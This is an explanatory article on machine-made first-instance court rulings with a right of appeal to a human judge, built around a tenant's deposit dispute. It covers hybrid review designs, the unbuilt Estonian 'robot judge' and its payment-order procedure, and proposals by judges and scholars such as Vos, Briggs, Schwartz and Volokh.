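# Machine rulings with a right of appeal to a human judge, and other hybrid designs for automated adjudication

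## What it means for a machine to rule first and a human to hear the appeal

Automated adjudication is the use of software to decide legal disputes or help decide them. One version would have a machine make the initial, or first-instance, decision in small and routine cases and let anyone dissatisfied appeal to a human judge. That initial decision would be a machine ruling, which binds the parties although no person has judged their case. Many schemes labelled "robot judge" do not include machine rulings. A machine ruling with an appeal to a judge is one of several hybrid designs, in which machines and people share the work of deciding cases.

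### One deposit, four designs

Suppose a tenant moves out of a flat and asks for her deposit of 900 euros back. The landlord refuses, saying she ruined the carpet, and he has an invoice for a new one. She has photographs and says the stain was there when she moved in. She brings a claim, he answers it, and a computer program processes what both have submitted. The result is that he may keep the money. What happens next depends on which of the four designs below is used, although the operator of each could truthfully tell her that a human can review the result.

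Under human sign-off, the program's result is only a draft, which a judge or court officer reads, may change, and signs. Nothing binds the tenant until then, so strictly speaking there is no machine ruling, and she gets a human decision without having to ask for one. But she can't see how carefully the signer reviewed the draft. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool of this type for debt cases in Los Angeles. A language model checks each file against seven legal requirements and makes recommendations, and court attorneys and judges decide. Those attorneys have about four minutes per case, for files that average some 55 pages. In an experiment with 66 law students, who had more time than that, the students with the tool were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement than those without it, and 25.9% faster.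 A draft can therefore improve human review, but it can also lead to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it enough. The designers tried to counter this by linking every recommendation to highlighted passages in the file.

Sign-off also makes the result harder for the tenant to challenge, because she needs to understand how the officer used the draft as well as how the program arrived at it. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) points out that this complication arises whenever a person has the final say over a model's recommendation.

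In a different design, an objection cancels the machine's ruling. Both parties receive the ruling with a deadline for objecting. If the tenant objects in time, the ruling lapses and a judge decides the case afresh. If she misses the deadline because she is abroad or has set the letter aside, the ruling becomes final and no person ever looks at her photographs. The Daily Journal's *The agentic referee* proposes something close to this for discovery disputes, which concern what evidence each side in an American lawsuit must hand over. An AI system would issue proposed rulings, either side could object to any portion, and the judge would decide the challenged points independently. The proposal relies on the parties to spot errors, since they have every incentive to do so. Litigants with lawyers to track deadlines are better placed to do this than a tenant on her own.

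To get a fresh rehearing, the tenant has to appeal, usually by a deadline and for a fee. A judge then hears the case from the beginning and gives no weight to the machine ruling, which lawyers call a hearing *de novo*. The judge does much the same work as after an objection, but the ruling normally stands in the meantime, and the landlord has the money. Nova Scotia already handles tenancy disputes this way with people at both stages. A residential tenancies officer decides, and the Small Claims Court hears the appeal *de novo*. The scope of the new hearing can still be disputed. In one case published by the Nova Scotia Courts, the appellant accepted that the hearing started again but argued that it could cover only the issues the officer had dealt with, and not an added claim for damages. The tenant might face the same argument if she wanted to tell the judge something that the program's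 form had no box for.

Judicial review gives her the least, because the court checks whether the decision was lawful or reasonable and does not decide the dispute again. The Ministry of Justice's *Guide to Civil Justice Statistics Quarterly* (2025) lists three grounds for challenging a public body's decision in England and Wales: illegality, irrationality (no reasonable person could have taken it) and procedural irregularity. The applicant first needs the court's permission. The Ministry's *Civil Justice Statistics Quarterly* (2026) reports that, of about 1,400 applications from 2025 that had reached the permission stage, judges initially let 320 through in full or in part. A judge on review could find the tenant's photographs convincing and still dismiss her case, because a reasonable decision-maker might have found otherwise. If she wins, the court usually sends the case back to whoever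 decided it, which in this design could be the machine.

Deposit disputes do reach judicial review. *Leung v. Ty* (2024), in the Supreme Court of British Columbia, concerned a deposit of 1,025 Canadian dollars, from which the landlord wanted 892.50 for a carpet. The province's Residential Tenancy Branch, a tribunal staffed by people, had heard the case first. Canadian Lawyer reports another case, in which tenants sought double their deposit through a process that allows decisions without a hearing. The landlord petitioned for judicial review, and the main questions were whether the procedure had been fair and whether the decision was "patently" unreasonable, a standard under which courts do not overturn decisions that are merely doubtful.

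A fifth route to a human is an opt-out, a right to choose the ordinary court before the alternative procedure begins. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), a study of recruitment, distinguishes an appeal, which adds a further review by a human, from an opt-out, which provides a human from the outset. The study borrows the economist Albert Hirschman's terms, calling the appeal a form of "voice" and the opt-out a form of "exit". The tenant must choose before she knows how the machine would rule, so an opt-out helps people who distrust the procedure but not those who trusted it and got a wrong answer.

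For 900 euros the tenant often has no full right of appeal today, so it would be unfair to measure any of this against one. The Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Änderung des Zuständigkeitsstreitwerts der Amtsgerichte* (2025) raised the threshold for civil appeals in Germany from 600 to 1,000 euros, effective January 2026. A German tenant who loses her whole deposit before a human judge can now appeal only if the court gives leave. In the Netherlands the claim must exceed 1,750 euros, according to the European e-Justice Portal. In Ireland either side may appeal a small claims order within 14 days for a fee, according to *Going to court with a small claim*, a guide from the consumer agency CCPC. Under a machine ruling with a right to a fresh hearing, the German or Dutch tenant could still get a human decision, but she would have to ask for it after losing.

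### Small claims and silent defendants

A small claim is a civil claim under a set value, which courts handle through a simplified procedure that people can manage without a lawyer. In England and Wales, the small claims track generally takes cases up to £10,000, and a hearing lasts about an hour. The Irish limit is 2,000 euros. The European Judicial Network's *Small claims* explains that the Irish procedure covers deposits for some rented homes, such as a room in a house where the owner also lives. Germany's local courts hear civil claims up to 10,000 euros, twice the previous limit, and the parties need no lawyer, as the Ministerium für Justiz und Verbraucherschutz Sachsen-Anhalt's *Bürgernahe und leistungsfähige Justiz in Sachsen-Anhalt* (2026) notes.

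If the landlord in an Irish case never replies, the court treats the claim as undisputed and orders him to pay, and the tenant need not attend. This is a default judgment, a ruling for the claimant because the defendant did not respond. Nearly all county court judgments in England and Wales are made this way. According to the Ministry of Justice, claimants brought 1.94 million county court claims in 2025, defendants contested 279,000, and 54,000 trials took place. The courts gave 1.2 million judgments that year, 93% of them by default. (These are totals for the year and don't follow the same cases through.) The courts were busier still in April to June 2026, when Legal Futures' *Record number of claims lodged at the county court* (2026) reports 571,250 new claims and 368,000 judgments, 94% of them by default. The Law Gazette (2026) reports that only 12,000 claims went to trial in those three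 months.

Part of the explanation is that credit card issuers, utilities and debt recovery companies file claims in bulk through a central office. They want a judgment mainly because it lets them enforce payment, for instance by sending a bailiff to take goods or by collecting through the debtor's employer. Filing one more claim takes such a company little effort. The ministry attributed much of the latest rise to private parking charges, and 245,000 of the spring's claims were for less than £500. According to the Registry Trust's *Q2 2026 Summary* (2026), nearly 89% of the new judgments registered in England and Wales that quarter were against consumers.

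People who are sued also often say nothing. In Los Angeles, defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases. Their silence is poor evidence that the claims are sound, though many presumably owe the money and see no point in replying. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had given default judgment to companies that buy up old debts. In 4% of them, a major defect, such as a debt too old to sue on, should have prevented the judgment. Another 10% should have ended in a smaller sum, and 32% contained errors that needed correcting before judgment.

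The deposit dispute differs from these cases. In *Court Information Technology*, the retired Dutch judge Dory Reiling sorts first-instance civil cases in the Netherlands by what the court has to do with them. In about 41%, nobody contests the claim or there is no second party, and the court issues a document that the claimant can enforce. In 36%, as in many family cases, the parties bring a joint proposal and the court checks that it is legal. Some 12% settle along the way. In the remaining 11%, a judge must decide a live dispute. The deposit dispute, with the tenant's photographs and the landlord's invoice, belongs in this group. The figures build on research from 2009, so the shares may have changed. Reiling advises automating the 41%, where the outcome is largely predictable from the papers. The proposal to have a machine decide and a judge hear appeals is most ambitious when applied to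 the 11%.

### Written rules and learned models

A rule-based system is software that applies steps written by people. For the deposit, one step might order the landlord to pay if he has neither returned the money nor sent a list of damage within thirty days. The program needs dates and amounts entered in separate fields. It gives the same answer every time it receives the same inputs, and someone who can read the rules can find mistakes in them. It cannot judge whether a worn carpet was still worth the price of a new one.

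A language model learns how text continues by training on very large amounts of it. It can process the tenant's emails and the landlord's invoice in their original form and write a reasoned decision about them. Nobody wrote the steps it follows to reach that decision, and Worledge and colleagues cite research showing that the explanations such models produce may not match how they reached the answer. This doesn't prove that their decisions are bad. In *Judge AI* (2026), researchers gave a popular language model the same experimental cases that Spamann and Klöhn had given human judges in earlier studies, and the model followed the law more accurately than the judges had. The researchers hesitate to call it the better judge because its strictness closely matched that of a group of students, whom most people would not consider qualified to be judges.

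Learned models and written rules can also work together. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) sketches a system for consumer claims under 10,000 euros in which a learned model handles the untidy documents, written rules determine the outcome, and people can correct the facts and run the case again. Most schemes that have operated are simpler and rule-based, including the German payment order and the Dutch e-Court. Newer ones, such as the AI arbitrators in the United States, use language models.

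### The attraction and the doubt

A machine that rules first could spare the tenant delay and expense. Small claims that reached trial in England and Wales in the spring of 2026 had taken a median of 41 weeks. In Ireland she would pay 25 euros to apply, and according to the Courts Service's *How to make a small claims application*, she could not recover the fee or anything for her time. Many people would decide that a claim wasn't worth bringing and let the landlord keep the money, and court statistics don't count claims that nobody brings. A ruling within days, at almost no cost, would make claiming more worthwhile. The American magistrate judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell (2026), in *More than tools*, argues that court procedure is a set of design choices, some made for another era, and that courts should ask whom it is failing. She hopes for AI that helps people through the process without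 replacing judgment. Hasday (2025) goes further and treats robot judges as a trade-off between accuracy and efficiency. Even if they were less accurate than human judges, one would still have to ask whether the time and money saved were worth it. A right of appeal should improve that trade-off, since a judge can correct some of the errors.

People may not use their right to appeal to a judge. Philip Manduca, a small claims adjudicator in Malta, says in MaltaToday's *I, Your Honour* that a human would need to hear appeals for people to have peace of mind. According to the same article, the courts' work would double if most first decisions were appealed. So the design saves money only if few people appeal, and it corrects errors only for those who do. A low number of appeals could mean that the rulings were right, or that the losers did not understand the letter, could not afford the fee or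 had given up. People who ignore a creditor's claim may behave differently once a machine has ruled against them, and finding out requires records of real appeals and objections.

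## The Estonian robot judge that was never built

The best-known example of a machine ruling with an appeal to a human judge is an Estonian "robot judge" that was never built. In March 2019 the magazine Wired reported that the Estonian justice ministry wanted one for small claims. Lawyers, universities and journalists repeated the story, and in at least one version the plan was described as a finished pilot. The ministry later denied ever having such a plan. It did hope to automate a fast court procedure for debts, in which software already produced the paperwork.

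### What Wired reported

Wired published the article on 25 March 2019. Legal Cheek's *Baltic nation's justice officials call on services of 28-year-old AI whizz* summarised it for British lawyers. It said that justice officials had asked Ott Velsberg, the government's chief data officer, to design an AI system to decide claims of less than 7,000 euros. The system would analyse the case documents and reach a decision, which the parties could appeal to a human judge. The work was at an early stage, and a pilot on contract disputes would probably start later that year. *Estonia set to introduce 'AI judge' in small claims court* (Vasdani, 2019), a column for Canadian lawyers, added that both parties would upload their documents to a court platform and that officials hoped to clear a backlog.

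Under that plan, the tenant in the deposit dispute would have uploaded her photographs and the landlord his invoice, and the software would have ruled on the carpet. Neither Legal Cheek nor Vasdani explained what the appeal would involve, including whether the judge would start afresh or only check the ruling for errors, and whether the landlord would keep the money in the meantime.

Neither of the two Estonian officials quoted in these accounts was talking about courts. Velsberg said, "We want the government to be as lean as possible," and argued that AI would help to keep up the quality of services with fewer civil servants. President Kersti Kaljulaid told a conference in Tallinn that AI in government services would let people specialise in what machines can never do. The robot judge appears only in paraphrase, as something the ministry had requested or that unnamed officials hoped for.

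Velsberg didn't work for the justice ministry either. He worked at the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Communications, according to a digest of the article published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. IAPP also reported 13 cases in which the technology had replaced Estonian government workers in some capacity, so a robot judge may have looked like a plausible next step.

The origin of the 7,000-euro figure is unclear. Estonia's *Code of Civil Procedure*, published in the state gazette Riigi Teataja, allows a court to use simplified rules for money claims of up to 3,500 euros, or 7,000 with interest and other extras. But those amounts took effect in January 2022, almost three years after the article. The fast procedure for debts had a ceiling of 6,400 euros, later raised to 8,000, according to NJORD Law Firm's *The new year brings changes in the expedited procedure*. Someone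 may have rounded a number or described the debt procedure loosely to a foreign reporter, but nothing in these accounts confirms either explanation.

Under Estonia's simplified rules, a court decides small contested disputes. It may do so without a hearing, gather evidence on its own initiative and leave the reasons out of its judgment, but it must hear a party who asks to be heard.

### From a request to a pilot

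The story changed as people retold it. Four days after the article appeared, *Can AI be a fair judge in court?* (2019), a Bournemouth University blog post, described the AI judge as Estonia's "latest ambitious project". It presented Velsberg as driving the project, whereas Legal Cheek reported that justice officials had approached him.

Vasdani's column of 10 April makes the project sound more advanced as it goes on. She first reports that the ministry had requested help with a design and that the procedure exists "in concept". A few lines later, she describes the project as "set to launch later this year". By the end, she refers to "Estonia's adoption of an AI judge" and uses it to warn Canadian lawyers that they could lose clients if they resist such changes.

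Harvard International Review's *Your Honor, AI*, which mentions events of December 2019, goes furthest, saying that the ministry and Velsberg had "developed and piloted" the software during that year. It opens with a quarrel between a tenant and a landlord, who would need a lawyer or a judge almost anywhere in the world "except Estonia". It also says Velsberg wanted to "eliminate the human element" but gives no source for the quotation. The claim of a pilot may come from Wired's original forecast of one later in 2019, which a writer looking back on the year could easily have assumed took place.

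Other versions stayed closer to the original but still treated it as fact. *Human/AI Teaming*, on the Columbia Law Review's website, opens with an Estonian team that "is designing" the system, and includes the document uploads and the appeal to a human judge. MaltaToday counted Estonia among the first countries to start developing such a system and presented it as a model that Malta seemed to be following.

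It is hard to tell how many recent papers still repeat the story, but Estonia remains a popular case study. *Judgment by Algorithm?* (2025), a policy proposal from California State University, San Bernardino, examines Estonia alongside China, South Africa and the United States. Its abstract recommends AI as a tool under human supervision and does not mention a robot judge, so it can't count as another repetition.

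### The ministry's correction

On 16 February 2022 the Estonian Ministry of Justice published a correction, saying it had received a lot of questions. *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* calls the Wired article misleading and denies that the Estonian public sector had ever had "that kind of project or even an ambition". The ministry was not developing a robot judge to replace human judges, either for small claims or for court procedure in general.

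The denial came almost three years late, and the ministry might have written the same thing if it had quietly dropped an embarrassing idea. An article in the Estonian courts' yearbook makes that less likely. It was written by Net Group, a software firm with a digital justice team, which had good reason to promote what machines could do. The firm illustrates its vision for the courts' information system with an imaginary claim from August 2021. A man takes his Volkswagen to a garage, the engine fails the next day, and he sues for 4,700 euros. The robot judge was supposed to decide contract disputes like this one, worth less than 7,000 euros.

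In Net Group's version, the software reads the claim, checks that the claimant has paid the court fee, and looks up the car in the register. It fills in standard rulings in advance and lists the legal conditions for damages. A judge decides whether to accept the case, and court officials work through the conditions one at a time. "We are not yet talking about the automation of decision making," the firm writes. The firm also says a computer could draft the reasoned final decision, but the judge would still assess the facts and decide. That arrangement would be human sign-off. For examples of AI that decides cases or runs hearings, the firm cites the Netherlands and China.

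The ministry had its own ambitious plans to replace paper and electronic files with data and to automate steps in every kind of procedure, including procedural decisions "where possible". It did not rule out AI that would assist judges and officials. In 2022, however, only two of its projects used machine learning. One transcribed court hearings, and the other removed names and personal details from published decisions.

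Because the robot judge was never built, Estonia has no record of machine rulings in contested small claims or of appeals from them. There is no data on how many losing parties would have appealed, how often judges would have disagreed with the software, or whether people without lawyers would have understood that they could appeal. Estonia therefore provides no evidence that the design works or that it fails.

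### The order for payment, step by step

The actual plan concerned the order for payment, a court order to pay a debt, which a creditor can get without a trial if the debtor does not object. Germany has a similar procedure. In Estonia, a single office handles all these cases. According to the Estonian Courts' *Payment Orders Department*, it is in the small town of Haapsalu and belongs to Pärnu County Court. The ministry estimates that the office handled about half of all Estonian civil cases in 2022.

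The European e-Justice Portal's *European payment order* describes the procedure as it stood in January 2025. The creditor applies online, through the courts' public portal or a direct link from its own computer system. The claim can be for up to 8,000 euros, including interest and other extras, and the extras may not exceed the debt itself. The creditor briefly describes the facts and the evidence it could produce in a lawsuit, but doesn't have to send the evidence. The court rejects applications that fall outside the rules, for instance because the debt is not yet due or the debtor is bankrupt. The creditor cannot appeal a refusal, but it can still file an ordinary lawsuit.

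If the application passes, the court sends the debtor a proposal for payment. The debtor has 15 days to pay or object, or 30 if the proposal was sent abroad. The debtor can object to all or part of the debt without giving reasons. The case then continues as an ordinary lawsuit, unless the creditor has asked for it to end if the debtor objects. If the debtor admits part of the debt, the court issues an order for that part and hears the rest.

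If the debtor neither pays nor objects, the court issues the order. The debtor then has another 15 days to appeal, but on much narrower grounds. They can argue that the proposal did not arrive in time through no fault of their own, that something beyond their control kept them from objecting, that the court seriously broke the conditions of the procedure, or that the claim is clearly unfounded. This is far from a full rehearing. A debtor who forgot to object has probably lost, even if a judge would have found the debt doubtful, because the easy way to reach a judge was to object before the court issued the order.

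The tenant could probably use this procedure to claim her 900 euros. The landlord could send the dispute about the carpet to court just by returning the form saying that he objected. The procedure doesn't require software or anyone in Haapsalu to look at a photograph.

The ministry said in 2022 that court officials carried out the proceedings, while the system tracked deadlines and generated and sent every document. The documents needed no signature. Some checks, such as those on the debtor's address, were still partly manual. The ministry did not say whether an official looked at each order before it went out. If nobody did, an order against a debtor who did not respond would come close to a machine ruling, although the machine would have established only that an acceptable application had come in and that no objection had followed. The ministry thought a procedure with so few fixed steps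 could run on its own in the future.

### Why the judges stopped part of it

Since then the procedure's main problem has been legal. ERR News' *Estonian courts stop processing expedited payment orders in payday loan cases* reports that the courts and the payment order department agreed to stop using it for consumer credit claims for the time being. Estonia has more than 80,000 consumer credit debtors. "We're just creating more debtors," said Kai Härmand, who heads the civil division of the court in Harju. Härmand explained that in these disputes a court has to check whether the lender followed the principles of responsible lending. The court must do this even if the borrower says nothing, but it can't when the creditor submits no evidence.

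The lenders did not all agree about this. Jonna Pechter, the head of Bigbank, said her company always checked a borrower's background, and that in the past customers had been responsible for giving the bank accurate information. She conceded that some lenders pay out immediately without further analysis.

Since 2018, Estonian law has barred the fast procedure for claims against consumers that rest on excessive default interest, or on credit that costs more than the law allows, according to a University of Tartu analysis on the website of the Estonian Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs (2026). A program can easily compare an interest rate with a limit, but it can't tell whether a lender properly checked the borrower's income, because the application doesn't contain that information. The analysis also notes a view that the rules are incompatible with the European Court of Justice's case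 law on unfair contract terms unless parliament amends them, and that no significant amendment had followed.

The Riigikogu, the Estonian parliament, has been discussing changes to the procedure. According to the minutes of a joint committee meeting, Jüri Puust, who spoke for the banking association, objected that the proposed changes partly ran ahead of the European court and of legal scholarship, and that it was unclear how the procedure should be reformed. Full automation would make little sense while judges and legislators disagree about which claims belong in the procedure.

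### What software does by late 2026

Official documents since 2022 show work on the payment order system, but no robot judge. In December 2023 the Centre of Registers and Information Systems, a state IT agency, was looking for a developer to work on the system. Its criteria for choosing one, *Hindamiskriteeriumid ja hinnatavad näitajad* (2023), put the job at 1,000 hours, or about six months for one person. That sounds more like an upgrade than a new way of deciding cases, though automating a few fixed steps might not take much longer.

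An October 2025 regulation from the Estonian Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs (2025) lets the ministry cut off a creditor's access to the direct link for three years if the creditor files false or incomplete data through it. The penalty matters because the court relies on the creditor's description of the debt. The justice minister, Liisa Pakosta, has also spoken of using AI to screen loan applicants, according to ERR News, which would happen before there was any debt to take to court.

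On this evidence, software tracks the deadlines and produces the paperwork, officials run the procedure, and disputed debts go to court. How much an official still does when the debtor stays silent is unclear, and Latvia's justice ministry has wanted to know too. In *Urgent*, an email to the ministry's Estonian counterpart, Rieksta-Liepiņa (2025) asked whether the Estonian procedure had ever generated an erroneous order and, if so, whether the debtor could appeal in the usual way. Latvia was planning payment orders that "would not be made by a judge or any other person", after only basic checks of the data. Those would be machine rulings, though only for undisputed debts, and Rieksta-Liepiņa's colleagues were already worried about what would happen when one contained a mistake.

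## Proposals for machine rulings open to human appeal

Sir Geoffrey Vos is the Master of the Rolls, the head of civil justice in England and Wales. In *Speech by the Master of the Rolls* (Vos, 2023), he told the Law Society of Scotland that AI might at some stage take some decisions in the courts, at first very minor ones. He said the parties should know which decisions come from judges and which from machines, and should always be able to appeal to a human judge.

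Other judges and several scholars have made related proposals. They disagree about which cases a machine should decide, and few explain how an appeal would work.

### Damages in minutes

Vos's usual example is compensation for an injury. Suppose a cyclist breaks her wrist, the driver's insurer accepts the blame, and only the sum is in dispute. A judge would look up what courts have awarded for similar injuries. In *What a difference a year makes*, Vos (2025) estimated that an AI could do this in a couple of minutes, whereas the cyclist might wait two years for a judge. In his *Keynote speech by the Master of the Rolls* at Durham University, Vos (2025) said that the AI would surely be even more attractive if she could still appeal to a judge. In his Edinburgh lecture *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary*, Vos (2026) noted that academics from the French group Le Club des Juristes have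 recommended considering algorithms for such claims.

The cyclist's case suits a machine because little of it is in dispute. The tenant's deposit involves far less money, but someone has to decide whether the stain was there when she moved in, and past awards won't help settle that.

Vos thinks court decisions differ from other official decisions because they are final. If a government computer miscalculates a pension, the pensioner can go to court, but there is no further body to correct the court. He concludes that a human must have the last word. At Durham, he also saw a difficulty with this view, which is that many people will ask why a machine shouldn't make the routine decisions if a human judge hears the appeal. The machine's ruling would then resemble the pension decision, a first answer that a person can still challenge.

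The machine's ruling is final, though, for a tenant who misses the deadline to appeal. Vos doesn't specify the kind of appeal either. He mentioned at Durham, while making a different point, that appeal courts don't reverse a decision merely because they would have seen the facts differently. An appeal of that sort might end without any human having decided who was telling the truth about the stain. The appeal would need to be a fresh hearing to give the tenant the human decision that Vos thinks she should have.

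### From appeal to consent

In 2023 Vos treated a right of appeal to a human judge as essential. In February 2026, in *Justice for all, justice for the accused*, he described having machines decide cases at first instance, with appeals to human judges, as a possibility that "raises problems about where the lines are to be drawn". That August, in the *John Lehane Memorial Lecture* in Sydney, he asked, without answering, whether the law should keep a final human appeal in every case.

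Vos now relies more on consent. In Sydney, he argued that the rule of law requires lawyers and judges to resist machine decisions unless the parties have given fully informed consent. Part of his reason is Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which entitles everyone to a hearing before an "independent and impartial tribunal". He thinks a machine probably can't be such a tribunal, because its training dictates its responses and it cannot feel mercy. He admits that upbringing also shapes human judges, and that he can see both sides. If he is right, a court could not impose a machine ruling on the tenant. But he does not object in principle to two businesses agreeing to machine-made arbitration.

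Consent has the same weakness as an opt-out, because the tenant must choose before she knows the result. It could also become a formality. In Edinburgh, Vos said that people should give up a human decision only if they understand what they are giving up, but he also predicted that acceptance would "rapidly become automatic" once they saw how much faster and cheaper the machine was. A company with good lawyers might accept automatically and still understand what it was giving up, but a tenant choosing between a ruling today and a hearing in 41 weeks may consent without giving much thought to Article 6.

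### A thousand drafts on a judge's desk

Vos doubts that a compromise in which the machine drafts rulings and a judge signs them would protect people for long. If a judge has 1,000 machine decisions to approve, he said in Sydney, pressure of time and money will inevitably lead to approval. Lord Briggs, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, asks in *AI and Civil Justice* (2026) whether litigants would really be getting a human judge if the judge only approved the AI's plan and reviewed its draft. He also wonders how judges who mostly review would keep up their skills.

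These doubts lead to what is probably the best argument for machine rulings with an appeal, which is that judges can spend more time on the cases people contest. Suppose a judge has 100 hours for 1,000 cases. If the judge has to sign a machine's draft in every case, each one gets six minutes. If the rulings took effect on their own and 50 losers appealed, the judge could spend two hours on each appeal. The other 950 cases would get no human attention, though a six-minute review might not have helped them much.

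*Civil Justice in the Age of AI* (Deputat, 2025), a master's thesis, would let the judge or one of the parties propose that an AI draft the whole judgment in low-value or simple cases. The court would tell both sides how it meant to use the AI and give them time to object, and an objection from either side would rule it out. Otherwise, a judge would check the draft, sign it and take responsibility for it. Only a human could hear an appeal. The parties could challenge the judgment, but not merely because an AI had helped write it.

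Some scholars see simplified procedures of this kind as a "zero instance", an extra stage below the court of first instance. Deputat disagrees, because small claims procedures exist to save time and money, and an extra level would undermine that. She partly bases her case for human involvement on Article 22 of the GDPR, the European data protection law, which lets people ask for human intervention after a fully automated decision. Article 22 covers individuals but not companies.

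### Kettles and parking tickets

Briggs starts from the workload of the courts. In a 2016 report he found that people had very poor access to justice for small and moderate claims, largely because lawyers cost too much. Now a free chatbot can turn a rambling account of a grievance into a passable claim, and he expects a "tsunami" of such claims. Court staff and judges take far longer to read a claim than the seconds a chatbot takes to write it. The civil courts made a surplus of about £100 million a year until the pandemic wiped it out, and Briggs doubts that taxpayers will fund many more judges while the criminal courts have such a backlog. He rejects raising fees to limit claims. He thinks AI that only summarises documents and helps with research would not raise productivity nearly enough.

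The remaining possibility is to replace the judge in some cases. Briggs calls whether to do so "the democratic question", because he thinks the public, and taxpayers in particular, should answer it rather than judges. He guesses that the average taxpayer might accept a robot for a dispute over a second-hand kettle bought on eBay. He thinks people would want a human when they could lose their liberty, their home or access to their children, or face financial ruin. He does not propose a right of appeal from the robot's ruling, so it is unclear whether the parties could ever take their case to a human judge.

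*Judge Says AI Could Be Used To Decide Simple Cases* (Janes, 2026) reports that Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, a High Court judge, told a London conference there was "definitely scope" for using AI in decision-making, which could mean anything from drafting for a judge to issuing a binding ruling. She has suggested traffic and parking disputes. Parking is a good candidate because the sums are small and a camera has often recorded when the car came and went, so a program can calculate how long it stayed. It is harder for a program to determine whether the payment machine was broken or a branch hid the sign, and a driver with a complaint like that needs a way to reach a person.

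People may welcome such decisions. In *Future for AI, Machine Learning and Assistive Technology in the Justice System*, Sir Robert Buckland (2025), a former Lord Chancellor, asks whether familiarity with AI will lead more and more people to consent readily to automated decisions in justice, and answers with "a resounding yes". In Sydney, Vos pointed to eBay, which handles 60 million disputes a year, 90% of them reportedly without human intervention. The comparison is limited because eBay, unlike a court, can't send a bailiff to enforce its decisions.

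In Northern Ireland, Judiciary NI's *BICBA Annual Law Forum Opening Address* (2025) responds to Vos by warning against treating civil and commercial cases as less in need of human judgment. It says the danger is two-tier justice, in which machines decide some cases and humans decide others.

### A dispute before the agentic referee

The Californian judge Karin Schwartz has worked out the steps in more detail than her English colleagues. Her proposal in the Daily Journal is an "agentic referee" for disputes over evidence. For example, a saleswoman suing her former employer for unpaid commission asks for 40 sets of documents, and the company refuses to hand over 25 of them. In the court department where Schwartz used to sit, the first free date for a hearing was more than four months away.

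Under Schwartz's plan, both sides first agree to use an AI system and settle the terms. The system receives the same papers the judge would have received: the complaint, the saleswoman's request and exhibits, the company's opposition and her reply. It may not look for facts elsewhere, and it may use only legal sources that people can verify. It works through the 25 refusals and proposes a reasoned ruling on each. Both sides see exactly what it produced.

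Suppose the system proposes that the company hand over 18 of the 25 sets of documents. The company objects to three of those rulings because the documents include letters to its lawyers. The saleswoman objects to one of the seven rulings that went against her. The judge then decides those four rulings independently and need not review the other 21.

Schwartz speaks of judicial responsibility for every decision, but she also says that much of the benefit disappears if the judge has to verify everything before the parties receive it. Unless a judge later checks the 21 unchallenged rulings, they are machine rulings to which both sides have chosen not to object.

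California's court rules require "reasonable steps" to verify AI material that judges and staff use. Schwartz argues that testing the system in advance, showing its work to both sides and having a judge decide their objections could together meet this requirement. If not, she thinks the rule may need to change. Judges must also decide matters personally, but she points out that California law already lets parties agree to send disputes to a human referee, on terms that can go considerably further than her proposal.

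Schwartz's proposal is the most careful of these. Judges would still make the harshest decisions, such as ending a case to punish one side for misconduct. Because each party must be able to scrutinise the proposed ruling and object, she limits the plan to parties who have lawyers and are of roughly equal capacity, which excludes a tenant without a lawyer.

### When a machine would be good enough

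Vos assumes that machines will in time decide many cases as reliably as judges. In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), the American law professor Eugene Volokh proposes testing this by entering software in opinion-writing competitions against human judges. If it won regularly and its operators could protect it from hackers, he argues, people should in principle accept it as a judge. On his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, he calls this the Modified John Henry Test, after the railway worker of American legend who raced a steam drill. He doesn't mind how the software reaches its answers, as long as readers find the opinions sound. In a lecture reported in Axios' *Can judging be automated?* (2018), he said it would be hard to justify preferring human judges whose work had proved worse.

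Volokh's draft of the essay would give the software other legal work before making it a judge. It would start as a court interpreter, then write briefs for lawyers, then draft opinions as a judge instructs, and then propose the outcome as well. Each job would give people some experience of the technology before they trusted it with the next. Volokh expects that making it a judge would probably require changes to the federal and state constitutions.

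A weakness of the test is that a persuasive opinion can be wrong. Volokh anticipates this objection, and his choice has some merit, since lawyers often can't agree on the correct answer. But at Durham, Vos mentioned experiments in which machines gave equally compelling reasons for opposite results. A contest between opinions also reveals little about the carpet, because a fluent opinion reads much the same whether its facts are right or wrong. Persuasiveness could affect appeals too, since the tenant is less likely to challenge a mistaken ruling the more convincing it sounds.

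In *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism* (2026), Jack Kieffaber is bolder than Volokh. He imagines a new democracy in 2030 where human legislators write the laws and a state-run language model, Judge.AI, applies them. People could also ask the model for an opinion in advance, so the landlord could find out whether he was entitled to the deposit before keeping it. Kieffaber argues that textualists, who hold that judges should follow the words of a statute, have to welcome such a system.

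In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, questions whether people have such a right and argues that a right to a well-calibrated machine decision would be better founded. Vos considers a human decision on the final outcome a fundamental right, which people can give up only by agreeing in advance to something else. Their disagreement affects what the appeal is for. If its purpose is to correct errors, a better machine makes it less necessary, and a second machine might even hear it. But people who are entitled to have a human judge them need the appeal however accurate the machine becomes.

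### The argument in steps

Most of these proposals share an argument, although nobody sets it out in quite this form:

1. The claims are small, so a wrong answer does limited harm.
2. Many people with good claims never bring them, or wait a long time for a hearing.
3. A machine can decide these claims quickly, cheaply and about as well as a judge.
4. When the machine gets a case wrong, the loser will appeal and a judge will correct it.
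5. A fast first ruling therefore leaves people better off.

Vos thinks most people are content with rougher justice for £50 than for millions. That is reasonable, but the same sum can matter more to one party than to the other. For example, 900 euros may be a month's rent to the tenant and a minor expense to a landlord with 40 flats. Briggs avoids this problem by looking at what a person stands to lose instead of the amount in dispute. But the court would then have to know that a debtor was close to bankruptcy before it could keep the case away from the machine.

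Many claims probably go unheard. Vos estimates that people and businesses in England and Wales have about 15 million disputes a year, nearly eight times the number of county court claims in 2025. Not every dispute that stays out of court is an injustice, because people settle many of them or drop them for good reasons. Richard Susskind, whom Briggs describes as having long been a lone voice in forecasting AI's influence on justice, asks in *Online Courts and the Future of Justice* (2019) whether a court is a place or a service. Anyone who considers it a service will see it as failing the people it never reaches.

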